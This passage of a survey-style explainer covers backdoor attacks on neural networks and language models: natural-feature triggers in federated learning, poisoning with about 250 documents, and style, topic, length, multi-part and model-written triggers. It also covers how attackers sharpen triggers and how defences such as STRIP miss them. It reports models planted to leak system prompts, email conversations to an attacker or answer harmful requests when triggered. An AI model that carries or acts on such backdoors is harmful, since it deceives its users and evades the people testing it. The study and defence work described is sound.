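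One experiment used three features that already occurred in CIFAR-10 as triggers: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). Three pictures of each kind were kept for testing. The attacker labelled the rest "bird" and mixed them with ordinary training pictures.

Averaging would normally dilute the attacker's contribution. The server computes the new shared model G' from the old one, G, and the participants' models L:

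G' = G + (η/n) × sum of (L - G)

There were n = 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round, and the step size η was 1, so only a hundredth of each participant's change was added to the shared model G. The attacker trained a backdoored model X and sent 100(X - G) as its change. Late in training, the honest participants' changes mostly cancel out, so the updated shared model G' is close to X.

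One such contribution raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in a single round without reducing accuracy on the main task. The rate then gradually fell as honest participants continued training. The backdoor triggered by the striped wall lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars, perhaps because honest participants' pictures were more similar to the green cars, so their updates overwrote that backdoor faster.

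These rates come from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three test pictures for each feature. They show that the backdoor worked on a few unseen pictures, but three pictures are too few to show how well it works on green cars in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who call these semantic backdoors, stress that nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use. In their example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to treat a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The advertiser's own posters would trigger the backdoor, whereas an attack using adversarial examples would require altering hundreds of billboards. Semantic backdoors also apply to text, where the trigger can be the ordinary beginning of a sentence.

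### Activation by accident

An attacker who uses a natural feature as the trigger has less control over when the backdoor activates. If the network responds to green cars, anyone who drives a green car past the camera activates the backdoor unknowingly.

The expected number of accidental activations per day is

N × p × r

where N is the number of inputs per day, p is the share of inputs that contain the feature, and r is the share of those on which the payload appears. If a system handles 100,000 inputs a day and 1 in 1,000 contains the feature, a backdoor that always works activates 100 times a day, or about once every 14 minutes. With a success rate of 95%, it activates 95 times. To keep the number below one a day, the attacker would need a feature that occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs.

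Unintended activations help an attacker who wants to cause as many road accidents as possible, but they can expose one who wants to enter a building as another person. If the system also identifies a stranger in similar sunglasses as that person, the attacker gains nothing and the building's owner has a reason to investigate.

Objects that resemble the trigger also cause accidental activations. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, such as scarves, masks and headbands. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, while the average activation rate for the sunglasses backdoor was about 20%. If lookalikes appeared in 1 in 100 inputs and activated a backdoor 20% of the time, the system in the example would have another 200 accidental activations a day, twice as many as from the trigger itself.

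The sunglasses result depended on which volunteers were in the training data. Three of the ten wore eyeglasses in their ordinary pictures, so the network learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. At first, only one of the 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested activated the backdoor at all. After Wenger and colleagues removed the three eyeglass wearers and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated it every time.

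An attacker can make accidental activations less common by training the model on correctly labelled pictures of objects that resemble the trigger. When the trigger was a bandana, adding pictures of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced these activations but didn't eliminate them. The input-aware attack relied on the same principle.

Attackers who choose common objects as triggers for convenience make accidental activation more likely. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) search existing image collections for objects that often appear beside many others, such as jeans, which appear in pictures of guitars, skateboards and motorcycles. The attacker only has to relabel those pictures, but a system that responds to jeans would often misbehave. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes an open drawer or an upside-down cup as a trigger for robots, either of which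 could occur in a kitchen on any day.

Even an object that the attacker places can be hard to control afterward. *FIGhost* (2025) points out that a sticker on a sign affects everyone who passes, and that someone has to return to remove it. Its attack instead uses fluorescent ink, which glows under ultraviolet light, so the attacker could presumably activate the trigger with a lamp when the target car approaches.

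### Backdoor or biased dataset

If a company trains a face-recognition system on photographs of its staff, and one employee wears sunglasses in every picture, the network may learn to identify anyone in sunglasses as that employee. An attacker could deliberately cause this by supplying the same photographs. The data and the trained network would be identical in both cases, so examining them could not reveal whether an attack had occurred.

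*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* cites earlier work on CIFAR-10 showing that adding antlers to a picture of something else makes a network more likely to classify it as a deer, even though nobody tampered with the training set. Under Tao and colleagues' definition, a strong enough bias of this kind would count as a backdoor.

Many attacks leave more evidence than the sunglasses example. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker labelled green cars as birds, which anyone looking at the pictures would notice. Wrong labels that all involve one feature and one target are suspicious, though a confused annotator could repeat the same mistake. If the labels are correct, signs of editing may reveal the attack, as with the pasted hats in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. An attacker who only selects genuine, correctly labelled pictures leaves neither kind of evidence, but has to find enough pictures that already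 show the feature and the target together.

In federated learning, even wrong labels stay hidden, because the server never receives the participants' pictures. The server could look for unusually large changes to the model, but honest participants with unusual data also send unusual changes. Some systems also combine the changes cryptographically, so the server can't inspect any one participant's contribution.

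The company can make much the same immediate repair for a bias as for a backdoor. It adds correctly labelled pictures that contradict the link between the feature and the wrong label, such as green cars labelled "car" or other employees in sunglasses, and trains the model again. As with DeepSeek-R1, whether the link was accidental or planted matters more for deciding what else to check.

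## Text, style and length as triggers in language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it converts into lists of numbers. From these lists it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Any property the model can compute from the input sequence can serve as a trigger. The most concrete triggers are exact strings, such as a rare word or a fixed phrase. Sentence structure is more abstract, followed by style or emotion, topic, language and finally the number of tokens. Thousands of different texts can satisfy the activation condition of an abstract trigger, so a defender has no single string to look for.

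### Exact strings and the number of poisoned documents

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption an attacker would need far more poisoned documents to attack them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They normally trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260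 billion tokens for the largest.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short made-up tag as the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They used gibberish as the payload because they could measure it without training the model any further. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of every setting and extra runs that halved or doubled the training text of the two smaller models.

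The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 20 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 20 equally likely options.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though this share was about 22 times smaller. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

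The pattern also held for other payloads. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used three Latin words to make it switch from English to German. The attack began to work after the model had seen roughly the same number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the training data.

In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a small set of examples, so that it refused harmful requests unless the Latin words followed them. Using an equation fitted to the results, they estimated that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other equations could fit the same data, so the small size of the increase matters more than the exact numbers.

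The models also learned to recognize the trigger string fairly precisely. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, answered 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but behaved normally on 93% of those that contained a similar-looking string.

The study did not test whether such a backdoor survives the full safety training that companies give a model before release, but a small simulation suggests that it might not. After Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the German-switching attack worked less than 30% of the time. Because this training directly countered the payload, it is a reasonable stand-in for safety training if the payload is something safety training already targets, such as answering harmful requests. It is a weaker stand-in if nobody thought to train against the payload.

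The experiments did not include more complex payloads, such as an agent taking malicious actions in particular situations, or models larger than 13 billion parameters trained from scratch. All the triggers were fixed strings, so using a style or a topic as the trigger might take more examples.

### Sentence structure, style and emotion

A rare word is easy to plant as a trigger but doesn't suit every payload. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several triggers on the same models after poisoning about 1% of the fine-tuning examples. In one task, the models sorted news articles by topic, and the attacker's label was "sports". In the other, they followed instructions, and the payload was a fixed sentence about humanity and AI.

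The table gives the attack success rates in per cent for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last column shows the rates after the backdoored model was fine-tuned again on clean instructions.

| Trigger | News articles | Instructions | Instructions, after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in a random place | 88.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixed phrase giving the year | 100 | 99.2 | 80.9 |
| Fixed phrase mentioning OpenAI | 100 | 99.1 | 61.4 |
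| Sentence structure, static version | 99.3 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence structure, dynamic version | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.5 |
| Emotional style | 100 | 99.6 | 94.1 |

The rare word usually changed a news label but almost never produced the target sentence. Producing the sentence requires the model to get many tokens in a row wrong, rather than just one label. Position may also have mattered, since the fixed phrases always came at the start of the instruction.

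The sentence-structure trigger was a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause, as in "When it rains, the streets flood", with no particular word required. After clean fine-tuning on instructions, the static version almost disappeared, while the dynamic version mostly survived. On news articles the result was reversed, and the static version had a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 4.3% for the dynamic one. How long a backdoor lasts evidently depends on the task as well as the trigger.

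The emotional-style attack, Paraesthesia, groups emotions into four combinations of pleasantness and intensity, from hostile (unpleasant and intense) to humble (pleasant and mild). A language model rewrites each chosen instruction eight times in the target emotion, and the attacker keeps the version closest in meaning to the original. The poisoned set therefore contains many wordings of, say, an impatient request, all paired with the same payload.

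On four models with about 7 billion parameters each, the attack succeeded 98.25–100% of the time. Clean accuracy on news articles mostly changed by less than a percentage point, though Mistral's fell from 95.3% to 90.2%.

To check that the models were responding to emotion, Liu and colleagues rewrote 200 emotional instructions of each kind in neutral language. The attack's success rate dropped from 93–99% to zero. They also removed capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji from angry or excited texts while keeping the emotional wording, and the attack still worked 93.1% of the time on average.

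The same surface signs sometimes triggered the payload when added to neutral instructions. Capitals alone did so 3.4% of the time, emoji alone 31.0%, and all the signs together 45.3%. The paper concludes that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor, but the 45.3% rate contradicts this. The models seem to have learned a condition broader than emotion, so a cheerful user who often writes with capitals and emoji could also trigger the payload.

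As with green cars, ordinary users could activate this backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use a style trigger to target a social group whose members tend to phrase their prompts similarly.

### Topic and language

A topic trigger lets an attacker slant what a model writes about a person, company or issue. The attacker may be the model's builder, such as a political group that publishes a free model which disparages its opponents.

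Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared topic triggers, which they call semantic, with word triggers, which they call syntactic. Their "syntactic" triggers are chosen words and don't depend on sentence structure.

In one study, researchers trained Llama 2 to write positively or negatively about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. With a topic trigger, any question on the subject was meant to produce the slant. With a word trigger, the question also had to contain words the attacker had chosen. Poisoned examples made up between 5% and 100% of the training set. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13 on the rescaled measure.

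Three of the attacks used topics as triggers. In Virtual Prompt Injection, GPT-4 wrote the slanted training answers by following an instruction that the attacker then removed. The other two attacks used Llama 2's own answers, either in ordinary fine-tuning or in preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring one. The table gives the average negativity of answers from the backdoors meant to make them negative.

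| Attack | Trigger | Answers written by | Average negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37 |
| Preference training | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.21 |
| Attack that adjusts the numbers representing a word | Word | Llama 2 | 0.22 |
| Attack that needs several words at once | Words | Llama 2 | 0.21 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias. The averages support this only weakly, because Virtual Prompt Injection had better training answers, and ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger did no better than the word triggers. At 5% poisoning, ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger scored 0.11 to 0.15, about the same as no backdoor, whereas Virtual Prompt Injection scored 0.25 to 0.51.

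Some of the high scores also came from damaged models. The highest, 0.61 for Joe Biden, came from a preference-trained model that got 21% on a test of four-option questions. Guessing would give 25%, and the untampered model got 46%.

At 100% poisoning, ordinary fine-tuning scored as high as 0.58, but the training set contained no clean examples to teach the model to respond normally on other subjects. A model that had become negative about everything could have scored just as well.

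The positive backdoors barely worked, with no score below 0.10. Das and colleagues explain that Llama 2 was already positive about these subjects, and that the positive training answers were harder for it to predict than the negative ones. The scale may also have contributed, because its lowest rating means no negativity and so barely separates a neutral answer from a very positive one.

The language of a request could work as a trigger, much as its topic can. For example, a model might write flawed code only for people who ask in Polish. Liu and colleagues cite *TuBA* (2025), which found that a backdoor planted through examples in one or two languages also worked in others. An attacker who wanted only Polish to activate the backdoor would probably have to add examples of normal answers in other languages, as the TrojAI team did with polygons on other classes of picture.

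### Input length

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used a trigger that doesn't depend on what the text says or how it says it. The activation condition is a threshold on the number of tokens in the input:

c(x) = 1, if L(x) ≥ τ
c(x) = 0, if L(x) < τ

L(x) is the length of everything the model reads, including earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt (the instructions that a company puts before the conversation), and τ is the threshold. Other tested conditions hold only within a range of lengths or at one exact length.

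A model has access to its input's length because it encodes each token's position, and the length follows from the positions. Most language models are transformers, which process all tokens in parallel and couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" without position information.

To poison the data, the attacker picks texts that are already long enough, or generates coherent ones, and changes their labels, so the texts contain no padding or strange words. The attacker needs to know roughly how the target model splits text into tokens.

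Wen and colleagues attacked versions of Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Phi-4 and Olmo-3 with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. One of the tasks was again sorting news articles. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 gave the attacker's label to every input that met the condition, for all three kinds of condition. Gemma-3 gave it to 99.49% of such inputs with the threshold condition and 96.88% with the exact-length condition. A clean Gemma-3 gives that label to 25% of such inputs, since it is the right answer for about a quarter of them.

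The exact-length backdoor lowered Gemma-3's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 91.01%. The drop on a general knowledge test was larger, at about 5.6 percentage points. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%, though results varied between runs.

Any normal training set contains long texts with correct labels, which weaken the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 correctly labelled texts that met the trigger condition, the threshold attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time, but the exact-length attack's success rate fell to 78.1%. A threshold covers many lengths, so the poisoned examples reinforce one another.

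The learned threshold is approximate. In another attack, a model was trained to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It already did so in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, and it did so every time only from 67 tokens on. The model had never seen these system prompts in training, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt it was given.

Wen and colleagues tried three defences:

- ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable, on the theory that a trigger will be among them. Its most aggressive setting lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions shortened some texts to below the threshold.
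- BAIT searches for outputs that a model is suspiciously ready to produce. It didn't flag the backdoored models.
- STRIP mixes an input with unrelated texts and checks whether the answer stays the same, as it would if a trigger were overriding the content. Each mixture was about 60 tokens longer than the original. With a threshold of 90, STRIP exposed the backdoor on inputs of 65 to 70 tokens but gave almost no signal on inputs of 25 to 34.

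STRIP would probably do worse against a trigger that requires an exact length or a range of lengths, since the added text could make the input too long to meet the condition. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who thinks of length could still detect the backdoor by comparing texts with the same meaning at different lengths.

Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor without removing it. After fine-tuning to sort news articles, the prompt-revealing model still revealed its system prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. Its accuracy on the news articles was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

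Length is hard to classify as either an added pattern or meaningful content, because it has no meaning but also requires no tampering. It fits better with meaningful content, since in both cases a user can meet the condition without anyone adding a pattern to the input.

### A conversation that drifts over the threshold

Suppose a shop uses a backdoored model as an assistant that can send emails. The threshold is 700 tokens, and the payload is an email to the attacker containing the conversation so far. The system prompt is 150 tokens long, each customer message is 40 and each reply is 90.

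The model reads 190 tokens (150 + 40) before its first reply, and each further exchange adds 130. The last column of the table shows how often a similar payload appeared at such lengths in a simulation by Wen and colleagues.

| Reply | Tokens read | Intended condition | Payload in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | c = 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 320 | c = 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 450 | c = 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 580 | c = 0 | 37% |
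| 5 | 710 | c = 1 | 75% |

The customer's fifth message might be "When will it arrive?", whose wording does not explain the model's faulty reply. If the shop's staff investigate by pasting the same question into a new conversation, the model again reads about 190 tokens and replies normally. They would have to replay the whole conversation to reproduce the fault.

The simulation was small, with 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens and 32 above 700. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the model may not have copied the whole conversation. They call the attack a proof of concept. The harm also depends on the shop's software, which might require a person to approve each email.

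The attacker can't control whose conversation leaks or when, as with other triggers that ordinary users can set off. An attacker who can send messages to the model could instead use an exact length, or combine the length with a secret word so that both are required.

### What happens inside the model

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry a backdoor. They studied GAPERON, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during training. The triggers are sequences of three Latin words, and the payload is a change of language. One sequence makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

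Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, small components that pass information from one token to another. Lasnier and colleagues tested them one at a time with a method called activation patching:

1. They gave the model an English text followed by a fake trigger, three other Latin words with the same number of tokens.
2. They replaced the output of one head with that head's average output on texts with the real trigger.
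3. They measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French (or German).

A large increase meant the head carried information about the trigger. A repeat of the test used no trigger and took the replacement output from texts that were already in French. This identified the heads that normally carry information about a text's language.

For each model and language, researchers compared the ten most important trigger heads with the ten most important language heads. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If five heads are shared, the lists contain 15 different heads, so the overlap is 5/15 = 0.33. The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random lists would have an average overlap below 0.01.

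In GAPERON, much of the trigger's signal runs through heads that the model already uses to keep track of language. The most strongly shared head also produced similar outputs for the trigger and for real text in the same language, although the degree of similarity varied widely between models. By contrast, *DeepPayload* attached a separate component to the model, and Gu and colleagues found neurons in BadNets that fired only when the sticker was present.

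The finding is stronger evidence against separate machinery for the payload than for the trigger. Any backdoor that makes a model write French has to use the parts that produce French, so some overlap is expected. Recognising the three Latin trigger words is a separate step, and signs of the trigger appeared within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. The overlap between heads doesn't show whether that step uses existing parts or new ones.

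Another test gave mixed support. Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads and measured how much harder it became for the model to predict the French or German continuation. German became harder to predict after both the trigger and ordinary German text, but the difficulty of predicting French did not change significantly in the two larger models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in GAPERON's training data, which may have made French a default that depends little on these heads. This explanation is plausible, but the French result is still weaker evidence.

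The length backdoor also appears to build on information the model already has. Wen and colleagues could easily tell from the early layers of both a clean and a backdoored Gemma-3 whether an input was long. This information faded somewhat towards the last layers of the clean model but stayed intact in the backdoored one, apparently because training preserved it.

They also changed the position numbers that the model receives, without changing the text. Adding 40 or 80 to every position in a short text made no difference. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the share of short texts given the attacker's label from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distance between position numbers, and a short text could set off the backdoor if its position numbers were spread out like those of a long text.

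If a backdoor uses parts of the model that normal behaviour also relies on, a defender can't simply remove them. Switching off the shared heads in GAPERON also made the model worse at predicting ordinary German. Whether harmful payloads reuse existing parts in the same way is unknown, since the GAPERON backdoors only change the output language.

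## Several conditions that must hold together

A backdoor triggered by a cheerful style or a long conversation can activate without the attacker's involvement. The attacker can make this rarer by requiring a second condition. Let c1 be 1 when the first condition holds and 0 otherwise, and let c2 do the same for the second. The table shows four ways to combine them.

| Rule | Activation condition | Example |
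|---|---|---|
| All parts present (AND) | c = c1 × c2 | A hat and a scarf in one picture |
| Any part is enough (OR) | c = 1 - (1 - c1)(1 - c2) | A hat or a scarf |
| Parts in sequence | c = 1 if c1 held in an earlier message and c2 holds in this one | A question about banks, then one about robbery |
| Accumulation | The stage rises with n, the number of parts seen so far | Reasoning that gets worse as trigger words add up |

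*LoRAScan* (2026) contrasts attacks that need all their triggers with attacks that plant several triggers in one model, each of which works alone. Adding triggers that work alone makes accidental activation more common, since each is another way to activate the backdoor. An attack can also combine different kinds of conditions, such as a sticker that works only after someone has adapted the model to a new task.

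### Source-specific backdoors

The simplest combination is a pattern plus a class of input:

c = (trigger present) × (input belongs to the source class)

A source-class-specific backdoor, a term used in *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), activates only when the trigger appears on an input from certain classes. For example, a yellow square might make a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on warning signs. With a source-class-agnostic backdoor, the square would make the model classify any sign as a speed limit sign.

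To make the backdoor reliably activate only under the narrower condition, the attacker also stamps the trigger on other signs and leaves their labels correct, as the TrojAI team did with its polygons.

A tester who has found the right sticker could still miss a source-specific backdoor by trying it on the wrong class. The class restriction hardly limits an attacker who only wanted to attack stop signs.

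Qiu and colleagues also count all-to-all attacks as source-specific. In these attacks, the trigger makes the model misclassify inputs from each class as a different wrong class. The payload depends on the input's class, but the trigger works on every class, so these attacks are source-agnostic by activation condition.

### Two ordinary features in one picture

Both parts of the trigger can be ordinary features, so the attacker doesn't need an odd-looking sticker. Lin, Xu and colleagues proposed this for images in *Composite backdoor attack for deep neural network by mixing existing benign features* (2020), which *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) cites. A hypothetical network might misclassify a picture only if it contains both a sun hat and sunglasses.

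Suppose each feature appears in 1 of 100 pictures, and the two are independent. Then

P(both) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. A system that handles 100,000 pictures a day would have 10 accidental activations, compared with 1,000 for a backdoor that responds to one of the features alone.

But people who wear sun hats are more likely than others to wear sunglasses. In general, P(both) is the probability of the first feature times the probability of the second given the first. If half the pictures with a sun hat also contain sunglasses, P(both) is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which means 500 accidental activations a day.

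Even a weak correlation spoils the original figure. For two features with the same frequency p and a correlation of ρ,

P(both) = p² + ρ × p(1 - p)

If two features each occur with probability p = 0.01 and have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, they occur together with probability 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109. At 100,000 inputs a day, that is 109 activations, about eleven times the figure for independent features. The attacker could choose features that rarely occur together, but would then have to arrange for them to appear in the same input.

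The calculation also assumes that the network requires both features. If the features are independent, 1,980 of the day's pictures have exactly one of them. If the network responds to 5% of those pictures, there are 99 more accidental activations, about ten times as many as the full combination causes.

### Keys in different parts of a prompt

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how often incomplete combinations activate a backdoor. Each prompt had an instruction (such as to detect the sentiment of a sentence) and an input (the sentence itself). They put one ordinary word, which they call a key, in each part. The model was meant to label the sentence "joy" when both keys were present.

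The attacker controls training and uses two kinds of altered examples. Some have the complete trigger and the attacker's label, while others have an incomplete trigger and the correct label. A trigger with n keys has 2^n - 2 incomplete combinations, so two keys give 2 and five keys give 30.

Even with these exceptions, the models still produced the payload when both keys were in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement absent from their training data. They had learned which words mattered but not where those words had to be. So Huang and colleagues added correctly labeled examples with both keys in the instruction, both in the input, or the two swapped.

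The table gives the percentage of test prompts that received the attacker's label, for two sizes of the LLaMA language model. The second column counts only training examples with the complete trigger.

| Model | Poisoned | Both keys in place | Instruction key only | Input key only | Both keys in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0% | 16.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1% | 28.1 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
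| LLaMA-7B | 3% | 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 1% | 50.8 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| LLaMA-30B | 3% | 96.5 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 5% | 50.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA-30B | 10% | 100 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The untampered model's 16.5% is probably due to sentences that really express joy, which the other columns leave out.

At 3% poisoning, LLaMA-7B separated complete from incomplete triggers almost perfectly. Across all seven incomplete or misplaced arrangements, it gave the attacker's target output 0.87–2.06% of the time, no more often than without a backdoor. However, the attacker has to alter more than 3% of the data, because that figure covers only the examples with complete triggers. There were also five kinds of exception, each with as many examples, so the altered examples came to 18% of the size of the original training set.

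At 1%, LLaMA-30B had mostly learned to respond to the input key. GPT-J-6B instead responded more to the instruction key, which worked 32.94% of the time on its own, compared with 81.50% for the complete trigger. At 3%, these rates were 3.44% and 96.17%. When Huang and colleagues then halved the number of exceptions, the instruction key alone worked 35.11% of the time.

The attack's success rate on LLaMA-30B fell by almost half when poisoning increased from 3% to 5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the exceptions too well and stop responding even to the complete trigger. They also conclude that larger models need more poisoned examples, but the success rates vary too much for that to be convincing.

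One attack splits its trigger between a picture and a question about it, putting a red patch in the picture and one word in the question. With 1% of the training data poisoned, LLaMA-7B gave the attacker's answer on one set of questions 88.97% of the time when both parts were present and 21.88% of the time when only the word was. With 5% poisoned, the rates were 95.70% and 6.00%. The patch alone almost never worked, but in some settings the word alone worked more than 60% of the time, so a split trigger doesn't always need both parts.

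### Why one part tends to be enough

If the training set contains only clean examples and examples with the complete trigger, a network could learn to activate the backdoor when the input contains both keys, the first key, the second key, or either key. All four rules fit the training data perfectly because they differ only on incomplete triggers, which the data don't include. The loss therefore doesn't favour the rule the attacker wants, which requires both keys.

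A simplified calculation shows why the network may stop following that rule. Suppose it adds w1 to a score when the first key is present and w2 when the second is, and produces the payload when the score exceeds 1. With w1 = w2 = 0.6, one key gives 0.6 and both give 1.2, so the network needs both. But training usually keeps rewarding greater confidence on the poisoned examples, which pushes the weights up. Once each weight reaches 1.1, either key alone produces the payload.

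Correctly labelled exceptions instead lower the two weights, because every activation on a single key now raises the loss. With too few exceptions the weights can stay too high, while too many may bring even their sum below the threshold, which would fit the drop in LLaMA-30B's success rate.

### Exclusivity

The same thing happens inside a single patch. A network trained on a whole patch has no reason to require all of it, so a damaged copy often works too. Qiu and colleagues call a changed trigger that still activates the backdoor a fuzzy trigger. A backdoor's exclusivity measures how little its trigger can change before it stops working:

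exclusivity = 1 - (largest change that still works / largest possible change)^(r√N)

Here r is the range of values a pixel can take, and N is the number of pixels in the trigger. For each of 100 triggered pictures, Qiu and colleagues search for the largest change to the trigger that still leaves it working, then average the results. An exclusivity of 0% means that the trigger still works after the largest possible change, and a value near 100% means that only a near-exact copy works.

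BELT raises exclusivity by splitting the poisoned pictures into two equal groups. One group has the whole trigger and the attacker's label, while the other has the trigger with 20% masked and keeps the correct label. Huang and colleagues used the same remedy for missing keys.

For a patch on CIFAR-10, exclusivity rose from 0% to 84.55%. It reached 87.09% when the attacker could also change the loss function to push whole and masked triggers further apart inside the network. The attack still succeeded at least 99.98% of the time, and clean accuracy didn't fall.

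The exponent magnifies small differences, so the rise is less dramatic than it sounds. With an exponent of 10, a trigger that still works after 90% of the largest possible change already has an exclusivity of 65%. In a further test of the patch, BELT reduced the largest change that still worked by only 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68. However, that is the most favourable change the search could find, and many smaller changes may well disable the trigger.

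Exclusivity rose less for other triggers. For a blended pattern, it rose from about 1% to 16–20%. For the input-aware attack, whose triggers should each work on only one picture, it rose from 6.18% to 30–37%. Training a network to reject another picture's trigger evidently doesn't make it reject a damaged copy of the right one.

### Topics spread over a conversation

A chat model rereads the earlier messages before each reply, so the parts of a trigger can arrive in different messages. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used topics as the parts in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*. In one version, the user asks harmful questions about robbery and drugs, and the model refuses the first question but answers the second. In the other, a harmless conversation about banks precedes a harmful question about robbery.

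The training set contained 2,000 such conversations out of about 24,000. Most of the rest were ordinary helpful conversations and refusals of harmful questions, including 2,000 refusals where only one trigger topic appeared. The table shows attack success rates (%) for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, in 100 test conversations per version.

| | Robbery and drugs | Bank, then robbery |
|---|---|---|
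| No backdoor | 12 | 3 |
| Backdoor | 94 | 93 |
| Backdoor, after further training on clean conversations | 72 | 71 |

With only one harmful trigger topic in the conversation, the backdoored model still gave safe answers 96% of the time. A safety test of single questions would therefore probably miss the backdoor. On a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the attack succeeded 76% and 86% of the time.

Hao and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the data used to implant it, which already included many conversations like those in the later clean training. The model handled these conversations well before the clean training, so that training barely changed its weights.

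The order of the topics matters in the second version because a question about banks contains no harmful request for the payload to act on. The two topics are also probably not independent, since someone who asks how to commit a robbery may well have asked about banks first.

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) spread three triggers over a conversation and found that models could learn to respond only to the combination. They note that this greatly enlarges the space a defender must search. A tester who knows the three trigger words but not which three of ten user messages contain them has 120 sets of messages to try, or 720 if the order of the words also matters.

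### A trigger that the model writes

The user doesn't have to write the trigger. In the attack by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, it is a word in one of the model's own earlier answers:

c = (trigger word in an earlier answer) × (harmful request now)

One attack uses the word "dormant" as its trigger. The word appeared in only 0.02–0.19% of exchanges in three collections of chats, but an innocent question about volcanoes or unused bank accounts can easily lead a model to write it. When the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies, even though neither of the user's messages contains the trigger.

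Each training set had 1,000 examples, of which 5–20% contained the trigger word and a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues paired these with examples in which the first answer lacked the word and the model refused the request. The pairs taught the model to give harmful answers only when the first answer contained the word.

Once the word had appeared, the four tested models complied with 83.78–100% of harmful requests. They still answered at least 96.97% of harmless requests normally, so the word alone had little effect.

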